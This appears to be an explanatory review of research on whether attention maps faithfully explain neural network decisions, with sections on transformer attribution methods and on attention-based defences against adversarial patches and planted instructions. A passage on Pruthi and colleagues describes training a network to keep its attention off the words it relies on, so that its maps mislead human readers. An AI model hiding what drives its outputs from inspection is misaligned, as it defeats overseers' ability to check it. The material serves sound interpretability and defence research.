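For the second test, they shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and took the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small even when one word had held most of the weight. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. They measured this difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and 0.69 for sets that put all their weight on different words. For a large number of texts, the search found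 weights with a divergence close to 0.69.

For example, the network gave one film review a 0.01 chance of being positive. A reader looking at the original weights would have concluded that the word "waste" determined this rating. Jain and Wallace found other weights that highlighted "was" instead and gave the same 0.01. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible.

In the three-token example, the weights 0.3, 0.7 and 0 also give an output of 0.7, with a divergence of about 0.15 from the original weights. An average review in the IMDB collection has 179 tokens, and the output is a single number, so many different sets of weights can usually produce the same output.

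The one clear exception was when the network decided from a hospital record that the patient had diabetes. Shuffling the weights then changed the prediction a lot, and very different weights that gave the same output were hard to find. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are strong evidence for diabetes, so moving weight away from them lowers the prediction. An instruction planted in an email might be similar, since the whole attack is in a few words, but none of these experiments included an attacker.

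### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used deletion with rescaling, as in the example above. They rescaled because the average would otherwise shrink towards values near zero that the network had never encountered in training. They deleted vectors entering the attention layer and left the original words in place, so the test only checked whether the weights ranked those vectors correctly. This is easier to pass than a test of whether the weights explain a prediction in terms of words.

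Their classifiers sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. In the main design, the network attends first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, and the researchers tested it by deleting sentences. Deleting the sentence with the highest weight usually changed the output more than deleting a random one, and in most exceptions the two sentences had nearly equal weights. So the weights carry some information about importance. But in 84 to 90% of documents, depending on the collection, neither deletion changed the decision, even though the collections averaged only 4 to 16 sentences per document. The researchers attribute this to redundancy, since several sentences often support the same answer and the classifier can do without any one of them.

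They therefore deleted items one after another, from the highest weight down, until the decision changed. If the weights identify what the decision rests on, this should take few deletions. For comparison, they deleted items in random order and in order of a gradient, which measured how steeply the network's confidence in its decision rose with each weight. Ordering by attention often worked better than random order but clearly worse than ordering by gradient. In 10 of 16 networks with an encoder (the part that mixes information between words or sentences before attention), the gradient order needed fewer deletions for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, documents where the gradient order needed fewer deletions outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

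Suppose the three-token network answers "yes" whenever o is above 0.5. Deleting tokens from highest weight to lowest raises the output from 0.7 to 2.33 and then to 5, so the answer remains "yes" until no tokens are left. Deleting token 3 first lowers the output to 0.22 and changes the answer to "no". Token 1 has the highest weight, and deleting it changes the output most, but its presence lowers the output, towards "no".

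The encoder also made a big difference. When Serrano and Smith replaced the recurrent encoder with one that uses only a few neighbouring words, the decision changed after far fewer deletions, at least in networks that attend directly to words. With no encoder, even fewer deletions were needed, and attention was about as good a guide as the gradient, or better. Even then, multiplying the weight by the gradient often gave a more efficient deletion order than either alone.

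### Do weights count if no model computed them?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to their search for different weights. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights directly, separately for each text, so they never showed that any network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide one explanation of an output even if others exist.

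They proposed four tests on two-way classification with a bidirectional LSTM. For the first, they trained the network with every attention weight fixed at the same value. If it does nearly as well, the task hardly needs attention, and the learned weights can't reveal much. The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the network finds, and 1 is perfect. With equal weights, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one collection of news articles and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the baseball and hockey posts. The researchers concluded that these two tasks were useless for the debate and dropped them. Some of Jain and Wallace's most striking results, including the correlations near zero, come from the baseball and hockey posts.

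For their second test, they trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting parameters, to measure how much attention varies between ordinary training runs. On short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), it was surprisingly stable. For records without diabetes it varied a lot, so very different weights for such a record are less remarkable than they seem. But this variation also weakens the case for attention a little. If ordinary training runs put the weight on different words and predict equally well, a reader has less reason to treat any one run's map as an explanation of the prediction.

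The third test put the LSTM's attention weights into a simpler network that processed each word without seeing its neighbours. The researchers compared how this network performed with the LSTM's weights, with equal weights, and with weights it learned itself. The table gives the F1 scores, with the LSTM's own results at the top.

| | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
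| LSTM, even weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, even weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, an adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the LSTM's weights than with its own, which is hard to explain if the LSTM's weights are arbitrary. This is evidence that the weights mark words useful for the task, but it doesn't show that the LSTM relied on those words, because a different network made the predictions.

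The adversary in the last row comes from the fourth test, which addresses the objection about detached weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to give the same predictions as the first while moving its attention as far away as possible, with a parameter λ setting the balance between the two aims. On IMDB, one such network reached an average divergence of 0.405 from the original weights with an F1 score of 0.906, slightly higher than the original network's. With a larger λ, the divergence rose to 0.615 and F1 was still 0.905. So a real network can have very different attention and practically the same predictions. However, the second network's weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found for single texts, and they were poor guides for the simple network on every task except anaemia.

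When the researchers set λ to zero, so that the second network only had to copy the first network's predictions, its attention on IMDB was very close to the original, with a divergence of 0.043. This suggests that training doesn't move attention far from the original weights unless it is made to. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, are less convinced by this kind of test. A network trained to copy another's predictions also copies its mistakes, which they think leads it to learn the same patterns in the data and therefore similar attention.

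### Why a recurrent network can do without its weights

Tutek and Šnajder also explain why such different weights can give similar outputs in these networks. The final layer is linear until its last step, so the network's raw score is a weighted average of the scores it would give to each position alone. For news articles that the network classified correctly, they computed a prediction from each position alone, and the right class got an average probability of 0.89. Almost any single position was therefore enough to predict the class, because the encoder had already spread the relevant information across the whole text. In the formula, every vᵢ is close to o, so aᵢ(vᵢ − o) is close to zero whatever the weights are.

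On IMDB reviews the average was lower, at 0.63, and the weights mattered more. Replacing them with even weights after training reduced the F1 score by 10 points out of 100, compared with 2.3 on the news articles. (The loss on IMDB is larger than in Wiegreffe and Pinter's test because their network had even weights during training too, and could adapt.)

To make the weights matter, Tutek and Šnajder added a training penalty on the distance between each word's original vector and the encoder's vector at the same position. On IMDB, the penalty lowered F1 by 1.2 points, and replacing the learned weights with equal ones then lowered it by 56 points. They consider this progress towards faithful explanations but say it is not sufficient. If changing the weights ruins the predictions, the network uses its weights, but the vector at a position might still contain information from other words.

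They also tried the ordinary network with more recurrent layers. The loss from even weights on IMDB fell from 10 points with one layer to 3.1 with two and 1.2 with three. They call these results far from conclusive, but the pattern fits the explanation, since each extra layer can spread information further before it reaches the attention layer.

### Training a network to hide what it uses

So far, the question has been whether a word with a high weight matters. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, tested the opposite inference, that a word with almost no weight doesn't matter. They chose words that a network needed for a task and trained it to keep its attention off them. If A is the total weight on the chosen words, their method adds this penalty to the usual training error:

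−λ log(1 − A)

The penalty is zero when A is zero and grows without limit as A approaches 1. With λ = 1, it is 0.69 when the words receive half the attention weight and 0.01 when they receive 1%.

In the first task, the network told surgeons from other physicians by their short biographies. Most surgeons in the data were men, and the researchers made gender more informative by removing 90% of the female surgeons and male physicians. In the second, the network identified a person's gender from biographies that the researchers had labelled by the pronouns in them. The third combined a film review with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, so only the review revealed the sentiment. In the fourth, the network predicted university admission from a reference letter that ended with the student's rank and percentile. The table shows the results for a bidirectional LSTM with λ = 0.1.

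| Task | Accuracy without the chosen words | Ordinary accuracy | Weight on the words | Accuracy with the penalty | Weight on the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.4% | 0.08% |
| Gender | 63.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 100% | below 0.000001% |
| Sentiment | 49.1% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 60.6% | 0.04% |
| Admission | 74.7% | 77.5% | 4.9% | 76.9% | 3.9% |

In the first two tasks, the network kept all the extra accuracy that it could get only from the chosen words, even though its attention map gave them almost no weight. On sentiment, it lost 16 percentage points of accuracy. On admissions, a penalty of 0.1 barely changed the weights, and a penalty of 1 changed them but lowered the accuracy to 74.2%, about what the network achieves without the rank and percentile. The deception also worked on BERT, a transformer for text, where the penalty applied to the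 class token's weights. BERT's accuracy on the sentiment task fell only from 90.8% to 90.7%, while the largest share of attention that any head gave to the review fell from 96.2% to below 0.01%.

Pruthi and colleagues then investigated how the information reached the output. When they set the remaining weights on the pronouns to zero, the LSTM trained to identify gender still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, because its encoder had copied the information to neighbouring positions. A simpler network with no encoder couldn't do this, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had instead made the pronouns' vectors longer, which can make up for a tiny weight. For example, a weight of 0.01 on a value of 50 contributes as much as a weight of 0.1 on a value of 5.

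To find out whether the maps would mislead people, the researchers showed three graduate students 50 biographies with the highlighted words for each of three networks. All three networks were about 96% accurate and relied on gender. From the highlighting, the students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary network's predictions. The figure was 0% for both the penalised network and an adversary trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method.

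The students also rated, from 1 to 4, how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions. The ordinary network averaged 3.00, the penalised one 2.67 and the adversary 1.00. The adversary usually put all its weight on one uninformative word, which looked odd, while the penalised network still highlighted sensible words such as "medicine". The study is tiny. Three students gave one rating each, so the gap between 3.00 and 2.67 is one point from one student, which is weaker evidence than the gap between 66% and 0%.

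This deception requires control over the training. Someone who only puts a sticker on a road sign or a sentence in an email can't retrain the network, so the result doesn't show that an input alone can hide an attack from the map. It does show that a region with little weight can still influence the output.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

The students trusted the penalised network's highlighting because it looked reasonable. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects what the output depended on. Much of Jain and Wallace's disagreement with Wiegreffe and Pinter is about which kind of explanation attention should provide. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on the kind one wants, and that it may still be useful as a plausible explanation even when other attention weights would give the same prediction.

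*Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) measured separately where a network's attention fell and which words its output depended on. The recurrent network read a sentence and predicted how one person or thing in it felt about another. In "I respect my collaborator", the feeling is positive, and human annotators had marked "respect" as the word that shows it. Training the network's attention to match these marks raised its accuracy on the MPQA dataset from 62.4% to 68.7%.

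They then asked online workers to compare the new attention maps with those of the same network without this training. The workers found the trained maps more plausible, preferring them in 34.7% of about 700 judgements and the untrained maps in 18.0%. The rest were draws.

To test faithfulness, the researchers masked each word in turn and found the one whose absence lowered the network's confidence most. They then counted how many words they had to check, from the highest attention weight to the lowest, to reach that word. On MPQA it took 17 words on average even with trained attention, and the words ranked above it held 69% of the weight. In a random order, the words ahead of it would be expected to hold about half. So the maps that people preferred were worse than chance at identifying the word that influenced the network most.

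On a second collection, where annotators had marked what is good or bad for whom, the same training improved both qualities. For sentences that the network classified correctly, the number of words to check fell from 8.5 to 2.0, and training with marks on only 100 examples lowered it to 2.1. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the marked passages in MPQA were too long and included words the network did not need. The marked passages in the second collection averaged fewer than two words.

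Researchers can easily confuse faithfulness with plausibility. Tutek and Šnajder, for instance, define a faithful set of weights as one that falls mostly on the words a human reader would consider relevant, which is closer to plausibility. The same confusion can also arise in the study of attacks. When a map shows high attention on a sticker, it looks right to anyone who knows that the sticker is there. To check that the classifier depended on the sticker, one has to change or remove it and see whether the output changes.

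### What each side established

Jain and Wallace found that in bidirectional LSTMs with one attention layer, the weights often agree poorly with other measures of importance, and very different weights can often give the same prediction. They got comparable results with the scaled dot-product scores that transformers use, so the scoring method isn't the cause, but these networks were still recurrent. Serrano and Smith found that a high weight is a noisy sign of importance in both recurrent and convolutional text classifiers, but a much better sign in their networks without an encoder.

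Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned weights are far from arbitrary on tasks that need attention, and that searching for different weights one text at a time overstates how much a network's weights could vary. However, their experiments with trained adversaries confirm a weaker form of the central claim. Pruthi and colleagues' result goes further than the other experiments because it covers a transformer as well as recurrent networks, and shows that a model can depend strongly on parts of the input with low weights.

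Attention seems to matter more outside simple classification. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling the weights changed more predictions in question answering on CNN stories. When Pruthi and colleagues forced a translation network to keep its attention off the matching source words, its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 24.4 to 20.6. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) likewise reports that weights were essential for explaining models that work on pairs of texts, but says the general question is still open.

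This evidence does not settle the question for vision transformers or current language models, which mix information through many layers and heads and need to be tested separately. How much the answer matters to defenders depends on how they use the map. A detector that only raises an alarm can work even if the weights don't show what the output depends on, provided that attacks change the weights in a recognisable way. But a defence that removes the region with the highest weights stops the attack only if the output depended on that region.

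## Which readings of attention in transformers are faithful?

The 2019 experiments mostly used networks with a single attention layer. In a transformer with many layers, a high weight on a position differs from a high weight on the input there, and the size of the difference depends on how strongly the layers mix the tokens. Rollout tries to solve this problem.

### How mixed the tokens are

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in a 12-layer version of BERT. For every token in every layer, they computed how strongly its vector responds to a small change in each input token, and scaled these responses into shares that sum to 1. The median share of a token's own input was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% at the sixth and 10.7% after the last. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so an even split would give each input about 1.7%. A token's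 own input usually remained its largest source, but in the last two layers another input contributed more in 30% of cases.

The vectors can nonetheless usually be matched to their input tokens. The researchers trained a linear map to turn last-layer vectors back into input vectors, and the nearest input token in the same text was the right one 93% of the time. If vision transformers behave similarly, a high late-layer weight on an adversarial patch's square probably points to the patch. A low weight is harder to interpret, because the patch's content may have reached the class token through other squares.

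Brunner and colleagues also proved that a head's output doesn't determine its attention weights when the input is long. A head in BERT averages value vectors with 64 entries, so with more than 65 tokens there are always other weights, also positive and summing to 1, that give exactly the same average. A base-size vision transformer has heads of the same size and 197 tokens, so a head's weights can change in at least 197 − 64 − 1 = 132 independent directions without affecting its output. But the proof, like Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights, doesn't show that the network would ever produce such weights.

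### Three ways to build the map

Raw attention, rollout and gradient-weighted attention all end by taking the class token's row of a matrix, but they build the matrix differently. Wₗ is again the matrix of attention weights in layer l, averaged over heads, and L is the last layer.

| Method | Matrix | Same map for every class? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | W_L | Yes |
| Rollout | A_L … A₂A₁, with Aₗ = 0.5 Wₗ + 0.5 I | Yes |
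| Gradient-weighted attention | (I + C_L) … (I + C₂)(I + C₁) | No |

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that read the start of a sentence and predicted whether the verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed, and compared the resulting ranking of words with the ranking by attention. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.71 for rollout. Raw attention did well only in the first layer (0.69), before much information had mixed between words.

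The advantage nearly disappeared on a larger pretrained model that classified the sentiment of film reviews. There, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout, compared with 0.46 and 0.54 on the verb task. The researchers' other method, attention flow, treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow from each input. It did about as well as rollout on the verb task, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, which is a lot for an image with 197 tokens.

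Rollout does not distinguish positive contributions from negative ones. It adds up every route from an input to a later token, as in the path-by-path form given in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022). A 12-layer vision transformer has more than 10²⁵ such routes from one image patch to the class token. Some carry content that raises the winning class's score and others lower it, but rollout adds them all because attention weights are never negative. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) argue in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that irrelevant tokens can therefore get high scores when their contributions should have cancelled out.

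Rollout's rows also tend to become more alike as layers are added. In the earlier two-layer example, the class token's final row was (0.56, 0.44) and the square's was (0.32, 0.68). Half the sum of the absolute differences between these rows is 0.24, compared with 0.4 for A₁ and 0.6 for A₂. In general, when such matrices are multiplied, this value for the result is at most the product of the values for the individual layers. If each of 12 layers had a value of 0.6, the final value would be at most about 0.002, and every token would have practically the same row. The class token's map would then show which inputs spread most through the whole network, with almost nothing specific to the class token. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* reports that rows did become more alike with depth in transformers trained to predict a person's age from blood chemistry and similar measurements.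 It also compares rollout's ranking of the measurements with one from an approximation to SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs. Some highly ranked variables were the same, but the full rankings agreed only weakly.

Gradient-weighted attention tries to keep only the weights that support a particular class. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, give the simpler version. Let Wₗₕ be the weights of head h in layer l, and let Gₗₕ hold the gradient of the class score with respect to each of those weights. Then

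Cₗ = the average over heads of (Gₗₕ ⊙ Wₗₕ)⁺

where ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and ⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. The identity matrix in the product again stands for the skip connections. In the previous section's three-token example, the gradient of the output with respect to a token's weight is that token's value, so the products are the contributions 0, 0.2 and 0.5. The token with a weight of 0.7 gets a score of zero. Heads whose weights barely affect the class score also drop out, whereas rollout's plain average treats every head as equally important.

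The 2020 version replaces Wₗₕ in this formula with a relevance score. The method computes this score by passing the class score back through every layer, including those without attention, while keeping the total constant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) names rollout and this kind of relevance propagation as the two methods that have become standard for transformers.

### What happens when the marked parts are removed

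Chefer and colleagues tested the maps on a base-size vision transformer and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They removed between 10% and 90% of each image's pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve. If a map is faithful, the area should be small when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first, because accuracy falls quickly, and large when the lowest-ranked pixels are removed first, because accuracy holds up.

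| Map | Highest-ranked removed first | Lowest-ranked removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Gradient-weighted, 2020 version | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Gradient-weighted, 2021 version | 17.32 | 54.61 |

Raw attention is the worst of these. The improvement from rollout to gradient weighting is smaller, especially when the least important pixels are removed first. The 2020 paper also tested a map from the last layer alone, using gradients and relevance but no multiplication across layers. It scored 18.01 and 52.43, so most of the improvement over raw attention came from identifying which weights supported the class, even without tracing content back through the network.

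Rollout can also fail badly on other architectures. In DETR, the object detector discussed earlier, one set of tokens represents the image and another represents the objects found in it. Chefer and colleagues turned each method's map into an outline of the object and scored the outlines for average precision out of 100. Their adaptation of rollout got 0.1, raw attention 5.6 and the gradient-weighted map 13.1. (This measures whether a map covers the object, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.)

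### Why removal can mislead

An image with half its pixels blanked out is unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy may fall because the network lost information it needed or simply because the image is unfamiliar.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large this effect can be. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still in the images, but the original network couldn't use it.

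The researchers also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which mattered, and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it stayed level until all 12 useless features, 75% of the total, were gone.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes removing the pixels that each method marks as important from all training and test images, then training a new network on the altered images. In its tests, several popular gradient-based methods did no better than ranking pixels at random. But the new network isn't the original one that needed explaining, and it may learn to use information that the original ignored. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also finds that this procedure favours blurry maps. It could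 therefore favour a 14-by-14 attention map, which is blurry once enlarged, over a gradient map with a value for every pixel.

Chefer and colleagues didn't retrain, so their figures may include some of this effect. It may be smaller than in Hooker and colleagues' test, since Gu and colleagues found vision transformers more robust to ordinary damage than ResNets. The effect applies to every map in the table, though not necessarily equally, because following one map may remove a solid block and following another may remove scattered squares.

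Researchers who study attacks have a better way to test whether a model's output depended on the patch. They made the attacked image from a clean one, so they can paste the original pixels back over the patch and run the model on an ordinary photograph instead of a strange input. If the correct answer returns, the output depended on the patch.

### Does the top-ranked part help or hurt?

Removing many parts of an input at once can hide a mistake about the most important one. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore checks polarity consistency, which means that a part with a positive score should support the model's answer and a part with a negative score should count against it.

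Their test takes the part with the largest score in absolute value, removes it, and computes

ΔC = confidence in the original answer before removal − confidence in it afterwards

If the part supported the answer, ΔC is positive. The map fails on that input when the score and ΔC have opposite signs. For example, suppose a model answers "donut" with a confidence of 0.6, and removing the region with the highest attention weight raises the confidence to 0.7. ΔC is then −0.1, so the region had lowered the model's confidence in "donut", and its positive weight counts as a violation. To reduce the problem of strange inputs, Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of removing a part: cutting it out, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a mask token or a vector of zeros.

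They tested nine methods on nine datasets, using networks that included two transformers for answering questions about images. Every method had some violations. Raw attention was one of the two worst. In one of the transformers, it had violations on about 40% of inputs, even though it did well there on two of the usual removal measures. Attention multiplied by its gradient did best on almost all networks and datasets, and they also split this product to find out why. The table shows the share of violations on Yelp reviews, AG News articles and VQA 2.0, a set of questions about images.

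| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The size of the gradient helped at least as much as its sign, which Liu and colleagues emphasise. In the second row, only the sign has changed, so the top-ranked part is the same as for raw attention. In the third row, all scores are still positive, so the improvement must come from choosing a different part. Raw attention therefore often picked a part that worked against the answer when a supporting part was available.

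The 40% figure is hard to judge without knowing how often a randomly chosen region would fail. If most regions hardly affect the answer, removing one could raise or lower the confidence almost by chance, so random regions might fail about half the time. Raw attention would then be only slightly better than guessing at this task.

Whether a region supports or opposes the predicted class matters for a defence that removes suspicious regions. When an attack succeeds, the model predicts the wrong class and the patch supports that prediction. If the region with the most attention is instead part of the real object and counts against the wrong class, removing it makes the model more confident in its mistake.

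Violations also increased for almost all the methods when Liu and colleagues added layers to their text classifiers. The transformers in these tests date from 2019 and are small by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to today's large language and vision-language models. But the trend gives no reason to expect raw attention to be more faithful in deeper networks. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) still lists the mixing of tokens in deep layers as a major limitation of reading raw attention.

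### Attention that goes to almost nothing

Language models often put a large share of their attention on the first few tokens of a text, even if these carry little content. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. They arise partly because softmax makes the weights sum to 1. When no token is useful to a head, the weight still has to go somewhere, and it has little effect on the head's output if it goes to a token with a very small value vector. The causal mask also favours early tokens, as it does in rollout.

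A similar pattern appeared in BERT, which has no causal mask. Earlier researchers had found that its middle layers gave a lot of attention to the separator, a token that only marks the end of a passage. Brunner and colleagues split the attention weights into a part that affects the head's output and a part that the value vectors cancel out. When they removed the second part, the peak on the separator disappeared. The two versions of the weights were identical for texts of up to 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as texts grew longer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) cites a related finding that higher attention weights on frequent tokens tend to go with shorter value vectors. A full stop or a separator with a large weight may therefore add very little to the head's output.

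A sink with a value of 0 still affects a head's output, because its weight controls how much the rest of the text contributes. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its weight to such a sink and 0.1 to a word with a value of 10. The output is 1, all of it from the word. If the sink's weight fell to 0.5, the word's weight would rise to 0.5 and the output to 5. Brunner and colleagues' split doesn't capture this effect because it doesn't require the remaining weights to sum to 1.

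Sinks also affect some of the scores that detectors use. A sink might take 0.95 of the last token's attention weight, leaving 0.03 for the user's instruction and 0.02 for the data. Kawasaki and Lee's ratio would then be 0.03/0.05 = 0.6, the same as with weights of 0.3 and 0.2. A score based on the instruction's weight alone would drop from 0.3 to 0.03, even without an attack.

Vision transformers can have a comparable artefact. Some background squares, such as a piece of plain sky, develop internal vectors far longer than those of other squares, and these squares can show up as bright spots on an attention map. A common explanation is that the network stores information about the whole image in these squares because little else needs to be stored there. Register tokens are extra learned tokens that, like the class token, correspond to no part of the image. Adding them gives the network another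 place to store this information and reduces the bright spots.

Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, saw something similar in XCiT, a relative of the vision transformer that also uses convolutions. They plotted the length of each square's key vector in the last attention layer. The plots highlighted meaningful parts of the image, but also had highly activated squares at random positions. These are example pictures, so they don't show how common the artefact is. A bright background square in the plot of a clean photograph could give a defender a false alarm, because an adversarial patch can look the same.

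### Tidier maps after adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked images so that it learns to classify them correctly. Croce and Hein compared DeiT-S, the small vision transformer from the earlier attack experiments, with a version trained to withstand changes of up to 4 of the 255 brightness steps per pixel. They plotted the class token's attention for each of the six heads in the last layer. The ordinary network's maps were mostly sparse and similar to one another. In the adversarially trained network, attention was on the object, and different heads picked out different parts of it. Adversarial training also removed the random bright squares in XCiT.

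Croce and Hein judged these maps by eye, so their finding is about plausibility. Adversarial training may well make a network depend more on the object, in which case the tidier maps could also be more faithful. Testing this would require removing the marked parts in both networks, or restoring them in attacked images, and comparing the effects.

Another of their experiments could help check whether attention maps are faithful. They placed an adversarial patch at every position in an image and recorded how much damage it could do there. In adversarially trained networks, the damage was greatest over features typical of the object's class, so the results formed a rough map of where the network was sensitive. The results for ordinary networks did not form such a map. A match between the attention maps and these damage maps would be much better evidence of faithfulness than the attention maps'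 appearance. A network with sensible-looking attention maps can also still be vulnerable to patches. In the same study, the adversarially trained DeiT-S correctly classified 66.4% of clean images but only 21.4% under the strongest patch attack.

### A useful signal without a faithful explanation

A detector that only raises an alarm doesn't need any of these maps to be faithful. If planted instructions reliably reduced the attention on a sink, a detector could work well by measuring that attention, even though the sink's weight doesn't show which words changed the output. Raw attention may be good enough for such a detector despite its poor results in removal tests.

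However, such a signal need not indicate whether the attack works. Suppose a researcher tests a detector on 200 attacked inputs, of which 150 fail to change the model's behaviour and 50 succeed. If the detector catches all 150 failed attacks and 30 of the successful ones, its detection rate is 90%, but it misses 40% of the attacks that do harm. The failed attacks may even be easier to catch, for instance because clumsy wording both disturbs the attention and makes the attack fail. Reporting a separate detection rate for successful attacks would show how many of them the detector misses.

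A faithful measure would also limit what an attacker can do. If a score measured how much the output depended on a piece of planted text, an attacker couldn't use that text to control the output without raising the score. If the score merely tended to be high during attacks, an attacker could control the output without raising it.

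## How are attention maps used to find and neutralise an adversarial patch?

To remove an adversarial patch's influence on the output, a defence usually scores each region of the image, masks or weakens the most suspicious regions, and runs the classifier again. The scores can come from attention weights, gradients or the pixels alone. According to the survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), most defences without a formal guarantee rely on either adversarial training or saliency maps.

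### A nine-square example

Suppose a transformer divides a photograph of a dog into nine squares, and an attacker has covered the bottom right square with a patch that makes the model classify the image as a toaster. A second, unaltered photograph shows a small bird in the middle of a plain sky. The table gives the share of the class token's attention on each square.

| | Dog with patch | Clean bird |
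|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.05, 0.06, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Middle row | 0.07, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.05, 0.50, 0.08 |
| Bottom row | 0.05, 0.07, 0.45 | 0.05, 0.08, 0.09 |

If attention were spread evenly, each square would get a share of 0.11. If the defender masks every square with more than three times that share, the mask removes the patch from the first photograph and the bird from the second.

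In a simplified classifier, each square adds a positive or negative number to a total. For the first photograph, a positive total means "dog" and a negative total means "toaster". For the second, a positive total means "bird" and a negative total means "kite".

| | Dog with patch | Clean bird |
|---|---|---|
| Square with the most attention | −6 | +4 |
| Other eight squares together | +3 | −1 |
| Total with no defence | −3, toaster | +3, bird |
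| Total after masking that square | +3, dog | −1, kite |
| Total after cutting its contribution to 40% | +0.6, dog | +0.6, bird |

Masking corrects the first answer but makes the second one wrong. No threshold would mask the patch and spare the bird, because the bird gets more attention. Reducing the square's contribution to 40% gives the right answer both times, but a stronger patch that contributed −10 would still make the answer wrong, since 40% of −10 is −4, and −4 + 3 = −1. Blurring a suspicious region is a similar compromise. It destroys a patch's fine detail and keeps a real object's rough shape and colour, but some of the patch's effect may survive.

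### Testing a suspicious region on other images

If the defender pasted the bird's square onto a picture of a car, the network would rarely classify the picture as a "bird", whereas many patches work on almost any image. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses this difference to detect attacks. It works with convolutional networks, so it finds suspicious regions with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based saliency map. Grad-CAM starts from the network's last feature maps, which are grids that record where in the image each learned feature occurs. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together and keeps only the positive values.

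Suppose the network classifies an image as "toaster". SentiNet cuts the image into segments, classifies each one separately, and keeps the two classes predicted with the most confidence other than "toaster", which might include "dog". It then computes a Grad-CAM map for "toaster" and keeps every point above 15% of the maximum. Because this region may include part of the dog, SentiNet also makes versions of it without the regions that support the other two classes. It pastes each version onto 100 clean images and counts how many the network now classifies as "toaster".

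A large region could change the network's answer just by covering the object in the picture. To check for this, SentiNet also pastes in regions of the same shape filled with random noise and records the network's average confidence. If the network stays confident with the noise but labels most images as toasters with the original region, the content of the region must be responsible. SentiNet fits a curve to these two measurements for clean images and flags any new image that falls too far outside it, so the defender needs no examples of attacks.

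In the main test, the patch covered about 25% of each image. It fooled VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, on 338 of 400 images, and SentiNet detected 333 of those attacks. Chou and his co-authors also filmed a banana beside a printed patch. In another test, they used a road-sign network whose training data had been altered by an attacker so that a yellow flower on a stop sign changed the network's answer.

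| Test | Attacks detected | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One patch | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Two patches | 99.2% | 4.8% |
| Printed patch on video | 93.7% | 9.8% |
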